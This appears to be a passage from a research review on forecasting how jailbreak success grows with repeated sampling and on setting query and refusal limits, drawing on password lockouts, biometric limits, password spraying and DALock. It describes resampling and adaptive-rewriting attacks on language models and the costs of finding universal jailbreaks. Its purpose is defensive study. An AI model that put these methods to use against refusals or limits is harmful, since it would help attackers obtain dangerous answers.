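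They attribute the difference to the safest requests in the set. If p is arbitrarily close to zero for some requests, the curve stays on a power law. If the added string gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success, no request keeps failing for long and the exponential factor appears. The change depended on the target model. Under attack, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it.

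Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, later argued that the data can be explained without a fixed power law or a true change to exponential growth, using a model from physics in which a particle must cross an energy barrier to escape from a trap. A request with an effective barrier E succeeds with probability p = e^(−E), so each increase of 2.3 in E makes success ten times less likely. Part of the barrier comes from the request and part from the random alteration, and a higher sampling temperature makes only the second part easier to cross. Across requests, E follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, which makes p log-normal.

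A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with a p extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. The exponent of the power law therefore keeps rising, approximately in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, divided by σ². In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of leveling off.

The apparent change to exponential growth could then come from the size of the test set. One of the 400 requests is the hardest. Once nearly all the others have succeeded, this request accounts for most of the unanswered share, and its chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially. Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that the change came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But these were Biroli's own data, and Halder and colleagues saw the change under a different kind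 of attack. Testing a much larger set of requests with the added strings could decide between the two accounts, because a real minimum p would produce the change at about the same number of attempts regardless of the set's size.

Biroli fitted the model to five small open-weight models, but tested the extrapolation from 100 to 10,000 altered copies per request on only two, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The predicted share of unanswered requests was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both, while a Beta fit was wrong by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This advantage matters less than it seems for the smaller model, because the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unanswered, or less than one request in a set of 400.

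Biroli also collected 30,000 answers per request, 300 for each of the 100 altered copies, to predict the result of only 10,000 single attempts. This tests whether the law extends to new alterations, but not whether a provider could save money by using it. Most of the alterations were noise added to the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot do. A smaller test with changed letters gave similar results.

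The main judge was also inaccurate. In a blind check on the smaller Qwen model, people agreed that an answer was harmful in only 14% of the cases the judge had marked as harmful. Biroli repeated the extrapolation with a stricter judge, whose verdicts people confirmed 79% of the time, and the log-normal model still predicted better than the Beta model. The evidence favors a drifting exponent for these two models, but whether the same is true of a large commercial model is uncertain.

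### From a curve to a query budget

To set a budget, a provider turns the forecast around and asks how many attempts would bring success to a given level. Feng and colleagues rearrange their formula for a target success rate τ:

N = n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

They tested it on three of their combinations, using 200 attempts to predict how many it would take to reach 95% success. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The relative errors reached 19%, even over this short range. A small error in the success rate becomes a larger error in the budget because the formula uses an exponent of 1/α, which is 2.5 when α is 0.4.

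The choice of curve matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts in a test. The table shows how many attempts it would take to reach 80% and 95% under different assumptions. All the curves except the one that assumes an equal p for every request have the same slope at 100 attempts, equivalent to an exponent of 0.4, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short test.

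| Assumed shape beyond 100 attempts | Attempts to reach 80% | Attempts to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a fixed exponent (Beta model) | 570 | 18,000 |
| Drifting exponent (log-normal p) | 410 | 2,800 |
| Power law with an exponential factor of 0.001 per attempt | 390 | 1,400 |
| The same p for every request | 180 | 330 |

The number of attempts allowed under the disputed curves differs by less than half at 80% success but by a factor of 13 at 95%. The fixed power law always allows the most attempts, so a provider that wrongly relied on it would set the limit too high. For example, a budget of 18,000 attempts chosen to hold success to 95% would let through more than 99% of the requests if the log-normal curve were correct.

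At low success rates, a provider can use the single-request formula as a worst case without knowing the shape of the success curve. If a share u of the requests is still unanswered after n independent attempts, then at least u^(N/n) will be unanswered after N, however much the chance of success per attempt varies between requests. For example, if 1% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the provider will tolerate 5%, it can safely allow 510 attempts. This bound is too strict if some requests are much harder than others, but it never underestimates the share that will succeed.

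The main uncertainty then comes from the measurement. One success among 159 requests gives a rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would lower the safe limit from more than 800 attempts to about 170. Testing more requests would therefore help a cautious provider more than a better theory of the curve would. Simulations by Feng and colleagues also support testing more requests. With a fixed total number of attempts, sending about 1,000 requests ten times each gave the most precise estimates of α.

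A query budget also changes which kind of model is safer. Biroli argues that a wide spread of barriers protects a model against very large numbers of attempts because it makes a few requests extremely hard, though it makes others easy. This advantage disappears when the budget is low, because success in the first few attempts depends on the average p, which equals e^(−μ+σ²/2) in the log-normal model and so increases with the spread. A provider that enforces a strict limit should therefore try to raise the lowest barriers first, unless it knows that the requests behind them are harmless.

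### Forecasting the most dangerous wording

The curves so far describe the average over a set of requests, but a provider may care more about the single most effective wording an attacker could find. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how well that wording would work using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to predict the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. They measure p for several hundred wordings, keep the ten highest values and extrapolate from them to the highest value among many thousands of wordings.

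The method first converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of wordings above a given score decreases in a roughly straight line as the score increases. Extending that line to a share of one in 100,000 gives the score, and therefore the p, to expect from the most effective of 100,000 wordings.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of questions they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its extreme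 end.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. A model can express the same information in many ways, so this understates the true p. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word, though a key word can also appear in a useless answer. The forecasts in that test were closer, with errors of about a factor of 1.5 on average.

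A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release. It is less useful for setting a query budget, because a tenfold error in p means a tenfold error in the number of attempts the provider can allow. A budget based on the best wording assumes that the attacker already knows that wording, so it overestimates the risk from an attacker who is still searching for it.

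### Where the forecasts break

All these methods assume that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that use the history of earlier attempts, Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers that do not adapt. This is a serious gap because, in AI4I's 2026 tests of Claude models, nearly all the confirmed successes came from a program that rewrote the request after each refusal. For such an attacker, p can rise from one attempt to the next, and even the cautious bound on the budget no longer holds.

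An attacker can also prepare between attempts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates success to the attacker's computing power instead of the number of attempts, and proposes a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A query budget does not limit computing power, so someone who spends a day refining a request on their own hardware uses only one attempt to send it. The provider may therefore count few attempts from its most capable attackers.

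A forecast also applies only to the kind of requests it came from. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe a particular set of requests, a particular attack and a particular judge, and that changing the requests may change every prediction. Biroli found that a fit to half of the requests predicted the other half well, but both halves came from the same public test set. A provider that wants a limit for questions about biological weapons would have to build a set of such questions, and may struggle to write enough to measure the hardest ones.

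A forecast can go out of date within months as the attacking or target model changes. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) compares more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target became more capable than the attacker. Upgrading the target may therefore make an existing query limit stricter than necessary, while the release of a stronger model that attackers can use may make it too loose.

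Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use. A provider would track the highest p among real requests and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. Unrepresentative test sets would also be less of a problem, because the data would come from actual users. The provider would have to sample many extra answers to the most suspicious requests, since it could not tell from a single refusal whether p was one in a hundred or one in a million.

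## What passwords and biometrics show about limits on attempts

Login systems faced the problem of repeated attempts long before language models did. An attacker can try one password after another on someone's account, and the service has to decide how many failures to allow. Designers of login systems often have an easier task than AI providers because they can set the chance of a lucky guess, for instance by choosing the length of a code. Their standards show how to set a limit on attempts when that chance is known. Decades of use have also shown how attackers get around such limits or use them against honest users.

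### The limit of 100 failures

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row with any one password, code or device on an account. The service must then disable that password, code or device until the user registers it again. The limit is meant to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. The standard gives the example of a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A limit of 10 would reduce that to 1 in 100,000 but send more forgetful users through recovery. Government agencies may set lower limits.

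NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same standard, sets a stricter limit of 10 failures in a row for a PIN that unlocks a security device. The PIN must have at least four characters and should have six. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. This is still ten times the risk in the six-digit code example, but the attacker also needs the device.

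The rules for resetting the count matter as much as the limit. When a service sends the user a new code, the count of failures carries over. Otherwise an attacker could keep requesting codes and make 100 guesses at each, and the chance of success would pass 50% after about 7,000 codes. A successful login normally does reset the count, so that a user's occasional typing errors don't add up over the years.

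Harsha, Morton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* that an attacker who can tell when the victim has logged in, for example from social media posts, can exploit this reset by staying under the cap between logins and never triggering the lockout. If the victim logs in daily, 99 guesses a day add up to about 36,000 a year, for a 3.6% chance against a fixed six-digit code. The cap of 100 is therefore not strictly a query budget, because the count resets every time the honest user logs in.

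### Biometric checks as noisy trials

A fingerprint reader or face scanner compares a new measurement with a stored one and accepts it if the two are similar enough. Two measurements of the same finger never agree exactly, so the check can accept an impostor or reject the right person. The chances of these two errors are called the false match rate and the false non-match rate. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

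After five failures in a row, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must switch off biometric login and offer another method if one is available. The limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system can detect artificial copies such as photographs or masks. If the false match rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and attempts are independent, an impostor has a 0.5% chance of success within 50 attempts and a 1% chance within 100. The delays make little difference to a patient impostor, since they add only about 22 minutes to 50 attempts and 45 minutes to 100.

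These risks are 50 to 100 times as high as in the example of the six-digit code. They are tolerable partly because the standard permits biometrics only together with a physical device, so an impostor would first have to steal the victim's phone or security key.

Honest users should almost never reach the limit. If the system wrongly rejects the right person 5% of the time, and each rejection is independent, five rejections in a row happen about once in three million logins. The true rate is higher because a cut or wet finger makes repeated failures more likely. The limit still works well because the system rejects the right person only about once in 20 attempts but rejects an impostor 9,999 times in 10,000.

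Temoshok and colleagues call biometric comparison probabilistic and the other authentication methods deterministic. A wrong guess at a fixed code eliminates one candidate, so the next guess is slightly more likely to be right. A failed biometric match eliminates nothing, and neither does a refusal from a language model. If there are 10,000 possible codes, an attacker who never repeats a guess is certain to succeed within 10,000 attempts, while an impostor with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each attempt has only a 63% chance of succeeding in the same number. The difference hardly matters under a strict limit, since both chances are almost exactly 0.5% at 50 attempts.

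The assumption that attempts are independent matters more. The false match rate is an average over many pairs of people, and an identical twin may match almost every time while most strangers never match. For a randomly chosen impostor, this variation can only reduce the chance of success within 50 attempts, as it does for harmful requests of varying difficulty. But a limit of 50 attempts gives little protection against a twin who matches almost every time.

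The required false match rate also applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate the victim. For people who present a fake fingerprint or a mask, the standard recommends only that tests show an acceptance rate below 7%. At 7%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 52% of the time, so a limit calculated for casual impostors offers very little protection against a prepared one.

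### A limit derived from leaked passwords

People do not choose passwords at random, so passwords are much easier to guess than the number of possible ones suggests. *Passlab* (Johnson, 2020), a short paper, describes a planned tool that helps system administrators calculate a limit on attempts from passwords people have actually used. The tool ranks a large list of leaked passwords by popularity and fits a power law that gives the probability of a password from its rank. The administrator adds up the probabilities from the top of the list and sets the limit just before the sum reaches the highest risk they will accept. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the most popular passwords and tries them in order.

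Johnson used passwords leaked in 2009 from RockYou, a maker of social media applications. On this curve, an attacker who tries the eight most common passwords on a randomly chosen account has just under a 2% chance of guessing correctly. The table extends the example to other limits on guesses, assuming that a password's popularity is exactly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law) and that eight guesses succeed 2% of the time.

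| Guesses allowed | Random six-digit code | Biometric check at 1 in 10,000 | Password chosen by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 3.8% |

Reducing the limit from 100 guesses to three makes a random code about 33 times safer but a user's password less than three times safer. Most of the risk to the password comes from the first few guesses, as in the best-of-N experiment.

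Banning the most popular passwords is more effective. NIST requires services to check new passwords against a list of common and compromised ones, and recommends a list long enough to cover what attackers are likely to try before they reach the limit. Under the same assumptions as in the table, banning the 100 most common passwords would lower an attacker's chance of success within 100 guesses from 3.8% to about 0.5%. Banning 10,000 would lower it to less than 0.01%, about the same as for a six-digit code. NIST notes that a much longer list adds little, because the limit already stops the attacker from reaching the rarer passwords.

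These calculations assume that users whose passwords are banned choose among the remaining ones in the same proportions as other users. If many of them just add a digit to the banned password, the protection will be weaker. Harsha and colleagues caution that the RockYou passwords may be weaker than those people choose for accounts they value more.

An attacker who knows the victim is much more dangerous. *Towards Exploring Cross-Regional and Cross-Platform Differences in Login Throttling* (Cai, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which guesses based on personal information succeeded about 70% of the time within 100 attempts. NIST's limit of 100 is therefore loose for a password such as a pet's name and a birth year, though it is strict for a random code. An administrator who relies on a curve of guessing success for the whole population would miss this risk,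 because a password that is rare overall can be an obvious guess for one person.

### The gap between online and offline guessing

A limit applies only to online guessing, where every guess goes through the service's server. Services usually store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that are easy to compute from a password but practically impossible to reverse. An attacker who steals the file of hashes can guess offline by hashing candidate passwords on their own hardware and looking for a match. No server counts these attempts, and the same problem arises with open-weight models.

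Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimate that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it can survive a million (10^6) guesses, and from offline guessing if it can survive 10^14. A million online guesses is roughly one every ten seconds for four months. The offline figure assumes that the attacker has 1,000 graphics processors, each making 10 billion guesses a second, and spreads four months of guessing over a million accounts.

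The same researchers explain in *Pushing on String* (2016) that a password able to survive 10^7 guesses is no safer in practice than one able to survive 10^13, because both survive an online attack and fall to an offline one. Any effort users spend getting from the lower figure to the higher is therefore wasted. The researchers also found little hope of getting most users to choose passwords that would survive an offline attack. At Carnegie Mellon University, which required at least eight characters of four different types, 48% of passwords fell within 10^14 guesses.

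The two thresholds are rough estimates, and the gap between them depends on what the service does. Limiting failed logins, for example, lowers the online threshold. Florêncio, Herley and Coskun found in 2007, in *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?*, that about 20 bits of strength, equivalent to a random choice among a million passwords, is enough to protect a single account if the service locks the account after about three failed logins. If each lock lasted a day, an attacker would get 1,095 guesses in a year and have about a 0.1% chance of guessing the password.

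The service can also slow offline guessing by using a hash that takes longer to calculate. Repeating the calculation 10,000 times lowers the offline threshold from 10^14 to 10^10, but honest users must wait for the same calculation at each login, which limits how slow the service can make the hash. A more complete solution is to make the hash depend on a secret key inside a tamper-resistant device. A stolen file is then useless without the device, and the attacker has to return to guessing online, where the service can count the attempts.

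*Pushing on String* also argues that the strongest passwords hardly matter to an organization, because an attacker who controls about 10% of its accounts can already reach nearly everything. The 10% estimate rests partly on well-known breaches that began with one or a few accounts, and the researchers think the true figure is probably lower. The argument applies less well to services whose accounts are largely unconnected. If the estimate is roughly right, an administrator should focus on the weakest passwords, as a blocklist does, instead of asking every user for a slightly better one.

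### When guessing stops paying

An attacker may give up before reaching the limit. In the model that Harsha and colleagues use, a rational attacker keeps guessing until the cost of one more guess, k, exceeds its expected reward. The reward is the value of the account, v, multiplied by the probability p_i that the i-th guess is correct, so the attacker stops when

v × p_i < k.

Since attackers try the most popular passwords first, p_i falls with each guess and eventually drops below k/v. Harsha and colleagues put the ratio of value to cost (v/k) at 100 to 1,000 for a hobby hacker, 10,000 to 100,000 for a criminal, and one million to ten million for a government. These assumed ratios vary so widely that the model is more useful for comparing defenses than for predicting what any one attacker will do.

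One such defense is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Harsha and colleagues estimate that paying a person to solve one costs about a tenth of a cent. If an account is worth $100 and the service requires a CAPTCHA for every guess, the ratio of the account's value to the cost of a guess is 100,000, and the attacker will try every password that more than one user in 100,000 has. On the Zipf curve from the table, the attacker would make about 740 guesses and have a 5.3% chance of success. If each guess cost 10 cents, the attacker would stop after seven and have a 1.9% chance. Making guesses a hundred times more expensive therefore prevents 99% of the guesses but only about two-thirds of the successes.

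Information about the victim has the opposite effect. It makes the remaining guesses more likely to be right, which gives the attacker reason to make more of them. Harsha and colleagues studied attackers who learn the length of a password by observing encrypted traffic, a weakness they found on at least 84 of the 100 most popular websites. At a ratio of one million, knowing the length would let the attacker crack an additional 19.5% of the passwords in their LinkedIn data. For a criminal with a ratio of 100,000, knowing the length would be worth about $7 per account.

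The stopping rule is different for a noisy check. If every attempt has the same known chance of success, the expected reward per attempt doesn't fall, so an attacker who finds the first attempt worthwhile will also find the thousandth so. Only a limit, an increase in the effort or money each attempt takes, or doubt about the true chance of success gives this attacker a reason to stop. With a random fixed code, the incentive to continue grows after each wrong guess because fewer candidates remain.

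### Lockout as a weapon, and password spraying

A lockout can shut out an account's owner because of someone else's guesses. Anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the service locks the account. Johnson warns of this denial of service, as do Harsha and colleagues. Stricter limits let an attacker do this with fewer requests. If a service locks an account for a day after three failures, an attacker can keep the owner out indefinitely with three requests a day.

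Harsha and colleagues distinguish soft lockouts, which expire after an hour or a day, from hard ones, which last until the user proves their identity in another way, such as by entering a code sent by text message. A soft lockout does less damage to a victim but is easier to evade, since a patient attacker can guess slowly enough to never trigger it.

Temoshok and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid locking out honest users. The service can require a test that screens out automated programs before each attempt, make users wait longer as they approach the limit, from 30 seconds up to an hour, or check the device, location and timing of a login for anything unusual. *Pushing on String* recommends treating familiar network addresses, those from which the user has logged in before, separately from unfamiliar ones, so that wrong guesses from unfamiliar addresses do not block logins from familiar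 ones. A victim at home could then still log in during an attack, but one who is traveling might not be able to. An attacker may also imitate the user's usual pattern of logins.

Some services replace the lockout with CAPTCHAs, which cannot shut the owner out, but an attacker can keep guessing for as long as solving them is worth the money. Harsha and colleagues ran an automated guessing program against their own Gmail test account, paid a service to have people solve the CAPTCHAs, and never triggered a lockout.

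In password spraying, an attacker avoids per-account limits by making only a few guesses at each of thousands of accounts. For example, three guesses a day at each of a million accounts add up to three million a day, although no single account shows anything unusual. In 2018, the US Department of Justice charged nine Iranians associated with the Mabna Institute over intrusions that used this method.

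A per-account limit on guesses caps the risk to each account but not the number of accounts an attacker can break into. If eight guesses succeed 2% of the time, an attacker who tries eight common passwords on each of 100,000 accounts will get into about 2,000 of them. This method, called password spraying, helps only attackers who don't need a particular account.

To detect spraying, a service has to count something other than failures per account. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2022) describes an earlier system, StopGuessing, that keeps a score for each network address. The score rises faster when the wrong passwords coming from that address are popular ones. Once the score passes a threshold, the system rejects every login from the address, even with the correct password, without revealing that the address is blocked. This prevents an attacker from learning that a guess was right, but an honest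 user at the same address also can't tell why the correct password fails. Attackers can also spread their guesses over many addresses with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

### DALock, which charges guesses by popularity

Blocki and Zhang's own system, DALock (short for "distribution-aware lock"), keeps a separate score for each account and relies on a difference between honest mistakes and attacks. Their example is John Smith, whose password is "J.S.UsesStr0ngpwd!" and who remembers the sentence behind it but not the exact spelling. He may need several tries, but almost nobody else would use any of his wrong versions as a password. An attacker who knows nothing about him starts with the most popular passwords.

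For each account, DALock counts consecutive failures, called the strike count, and also keeps a second total, the hit count. When someone enters a wrong password, the system estimates the share of all users who have that password and adds this share to the hit count. Once the hit count exceeds a threshold, Ψ, the system locks the account. Suppose Ψ is 1%, and 0.6% of users have one popular password and 0.5% have another. Trying both brings the hit count to 1.1% and locks the account, while thousands of John Smith's mistakes would barely raise the hit count because so few users have those passwords.

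If the estimates are accurate, the hit count for a set of different guesses equals the attacker's chance of opening a randomly chosen account with them, because it adds up the guesses' shares. The threshold Ψ therefore keeps that chance close to Ψ or below, however many guesses the attacker makes. An ordinary limit on failures allows the same number of guesses whether each has a 0.6% chance of being right or a one-in-a-billion chance.

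DALock can estimate the shares with a password strength meter or a count sketch, a compact table that gives approximate frequencies without storing the passwords. Each new password changes a few entries in the table, and the system reads those entries to estimate how many users chose it. Blocki and Zhang add random noise to the table so that someone who steals it learns very little about any one user's password.

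An attacker can exploit errors in DALock's estimates by looking for passwords that are more popular than estimated. Blocki and Zhang treat this as a knapsack problem, in which the attacker chooses the set of guesses with the highest total real probability while keeping the sum of their estimated shares at or below Ψ. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, but they found that a simple method comes close to it on real password data, so their simulated attacker uses that method.

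They then simulated a login server with real password datasets and compared DALock with rules that lock an account after three or ten failures. The simulated users made typing errors at rates measured in earlier studies. In one simulation, DALock reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.05% and locked out 0.08% of the accounts not under attack, compared with 4% under the three-failure rule.

The attacker's success rate without DALock was 1%, but the two versions of the paper attribute this figure to different rules. The preprint, *DALock* (2020), attributes it to a ten-strike rule, while the abstract of the published version attributes it to a three-strike rule. The reduction is twentyfold in both versions. If the preprint is right, the headline comparison uses the ten-strike rule for security and the three-strike rule for convenience, which makes DALock's improvement look larger than it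 would if both were compared with the same rule.

Much of DALock's advantage also disappears if the service bans common passwords. In that case, according to the preprint, the attacker succeeded 0.048% of the time against DALock and 0.092% under three strikes. DALock is still about twice as secure, and the three-strikes rule is still inconvenient for users, but a blocklist provides much of the security with a far simpler system.

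Nobody knows yet how DALock would work with real people, and Blocki and Zhang acknowledge that only a long-term study of users could establish this. They also assume an attacker with no information about individual victims. A guess built from someone's name and birthday is rare in the population, so DALock adds almost nothing to the hit count even if the guess is very likely to be right for that person. Against an attacker who has such information, only the ordinary strike count helps. More generally, weighting failures works as long as the weights reflect the attacker's real chance of success.

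### Limits on real websites

Many websites do not limit password guesses, although standards have long recommended it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* reports tests of about 18,000 sites in which a program created accounts and then tried to log in. Only around 25% to 30% of the sites limited login attempts, and most of the others apparently had no limit.

*Will Any Password Do?* (2018) describes tests of 12 services in which researchers tried to get into their own accounts as if they had forgotten the password. The services responded with widely differing combinations of CAPTCHAs, temporary blocks and lockouts. Large services usually combined several measures, while smaller sites tended to lock the account and involve the user.

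The number of guesses testers can make depends on how persistent they are. In *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested 182 sites and switched network addresses to get around blocks where they could. But Cai and colleagues point out that the testers did not solve CAPTCHAs. The testers also used addresses belonging to cloud companies, which site operators may already distrust. An attacker with better resources could have made more guesses.

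Cai and colleagues therefore worked by hand, as a careful attacker would. They chose ten Chinese and ten non-Chinese services, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, QQ and Baidu, each with at least 186 million active users. On each service they entered up to 25 common wrong passwords, first on the website and then in the phone app. When the service blocked them, they cleared their browser data, changed network address or switched to the other platform. They solved more than 300 CAPTCHAs. Finally, they entered the correct password to see whether an attacker who eventually guessed it would get in.

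The Chinese services generally had more complex CAPTCHAs, stricter lockouts and more checks by text message. The non-Chinese services were more likely to accept the correct password after a long series of wrong guesses. Accepting it after 25 failures is well within NIST's limit of 100. These services may also have relied on signs of risk that a careful tester with a normal device and a university network address would not trigger.

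On some services, the website and the app counted failures separately. An attacker who had used up the guesses on one could continue on the other, so the real limit was the sum of the two. Cai and colleagues also found cases in which one platform was more permissive, so testing only the website would have been misleading about how many guesses the service allowed.

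## Calculating a limit for refused requests

A login service can calculate its limit from the chance of a lucky guess. For an AI provider, a limit on refused requests makes an attack more expensive but doesn't cap the total number of attempts. The provider therefore also needs to know how much a success is worth to the attacker and how much a new account costs.

### Where the comparison with passwords fails

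A refusal doesn't rule out any possibilities the way a wrong guess at a fixed code does, so repeated attempts never guarantee success. Success is also harder to recognize, because a model may comply but give a wrong answer, whereas a server accepts only the right password. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that draw answers until one passes an automatic check, such as a set of code tests. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, drawing more answers does not reduce that error. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. An attacker who would lose weeks to a faulty procedure has a similar reason to stop early.

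Jailbreaks can also make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that they lowered the usefulness of answers by up to 91%, though some caused no loss. If only a share u of the compliant answers is useful, the attacker's chance of getting a useful answer per attempt is p × u. But providers should not count on this effect. *The Jailbreak Tax* found that it was no smaller in larger models, but compared only three Llama 3.1 models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite for newer and stronger models.

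The most important difference from a limit on password guesses is that a limit on refused requests applies to the attacker's own account. After a lockout, the attacker can open another account and continue with the same request. A password limit protects the victim's account, which the attacker cannot copy, so a lockout stops the attack on that victim no matter how many computers the attacker has. Limiting the requester's account does benefit honest users, because a stranger can lock them out only by getting into their account or planting instructions in material that the model reads for them.

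The rewards also differ. Password thieves often need many cheap successes, while someone attacking a language model may want a single answer and value it far more highly. *Cost-Asymmetric Memory Hard Password Hashing* (2022) cites black-market prices of $4 to $30 for most stolen passwords and about $1 for a Yahoo email account. *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (2020) points out that a thief who sells many passwords also drives the price down.

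### The price of an attack

A formula for a related problem appears in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which studies how someone could rig Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. If the attacker needs N actions and each account allows m, the attack costs

(N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of preparation.

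With no defenses, one account is enough, and nearly all of the cost of about $440 is preparation. A vote-rigger can estimate N in advance, but in a resampling attack N depends on luck.

Suppose that each query costs c, each usable account costs a, and the provider locks an account after B refusals. The attacker needs 1/p queries on average, which cost c/p. Each account produces a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − (1 − p)^B) accounts on average. The expected cost of one success is therefore

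c/p + a/(1 − (1 − p)^B).

The attack is profitable if its value to the attacker, v, exceeds this cost. When p × B is small, the formula simplifies to about (c + a/B)/p, so the limit effectively adds a/B to the cost of each query. To make the attack unprofitable, the provider needs a limit no higher than about a/(pv − c).

The table gives the highest limit that makes the attack unprofitable on average. It uses invented figures, including $20 per account and one cent per query.

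| Per-query success rate p | Expected cost with no limit | Highest deterrent limit if v = $1,000 | If v = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $21 | 2 | none low enough |
| 0.1% | $30 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01% | $120 | 224 | 20 |
| 0.001% | $1,020 | no limit needed | 222 |

A limit on refusals adds much more protection when p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is already low. At p = 0.01%, a limit of 224 refusals raises the attacker's expected cost from $120 to about $1,003, but at p = 1%, the same limit raises it only from $21 to $23. If p is above about 2%, even locking an account after one refusal does not deter an attacker who values success at $1,000, because about 50 accounts are enough on average.

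The limit needed to deter attackers may be too low for honest users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the cap on ordinary users' behavior, for example by setting it at the median. For refusals, the median would be far too strict, because up to half of honest users would exceed it. If no limit both deters attackers and is acceptable to honest users, the provider has to lower p or make accounts more expensive. Doubling the account cost roughly doubles the limit the provider can allow.

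The formula also describes an average. An attacker who misjudges the odds and tries one account under the limit of 224 spends about $22 and has a 2.2% chance of success. If a hundred people make that mistake, about two will succeed.

Published estimates of the cost of an attack tend to leave out the cost of accounts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one technique that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and calculated with 95% confidence that finding one, if it exists, would cost at least $14,200. Their formula multiplies the price per attempt by the number of techniques tried and the attempts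 per technique. It doesn't include accounts or bans.

Bans could raise these costs substantially. In the first round of testing, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of techniques on 40 harmful requests, or 60,000 requests per model. On a model that refused nearly all of them, a limit of 100 refusals per account would have used up about 600 accounts, which would cost $12,000 at the invented price of $20 each. But the search has to succeed only once, because anyone who then learns the technique has a p of 75% or more, and no practical limit on refusals will stop them.

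A provider could also charge for refusals directly. *DALock* mentions a proposal for logins in which the user pays a small deposit and gets it back after entering the right password. If each refusal cost an AI user a nine-cent deposit, the expected cost of a success at p = 0.01% would be about $1,000, the same as with a limit of 224 refusals per $20 account. Opening more accounts would not reduce this cost. But to keep the same expected cost at p = 1%, the deposit would have to be about $10, and honest users would lose it whenever the model refused them by mistake.

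### An attacker who does not know p

So far the attacker has known p. A real attacker has to guess it and becomes more pessimistic with each refusal. Under the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use, the expected p after n refusals is α/(α+β+n). By the stopping rule that Harsha and colleagues apply to passwords, the attacker therefore gives up when

v × α/(α+β+n) < cost of one attempt.

The table uses the earlier example of α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average p of about 9%. The assumed values are again $1,000 for a success, $20 for an account and one cent for a query. The table spreads the price of each account evenly over the attempts that account allows.

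| Refusals allowed per account | Cost per attempt | Attempts before giving up | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.01 | about 40,000 | 98% |
| 100 | $0.21 | about 1,900 | 92% |
| 10 | $2.01 | about 195 | 80% |
| 1 | $20.01 | 16 | 49% |

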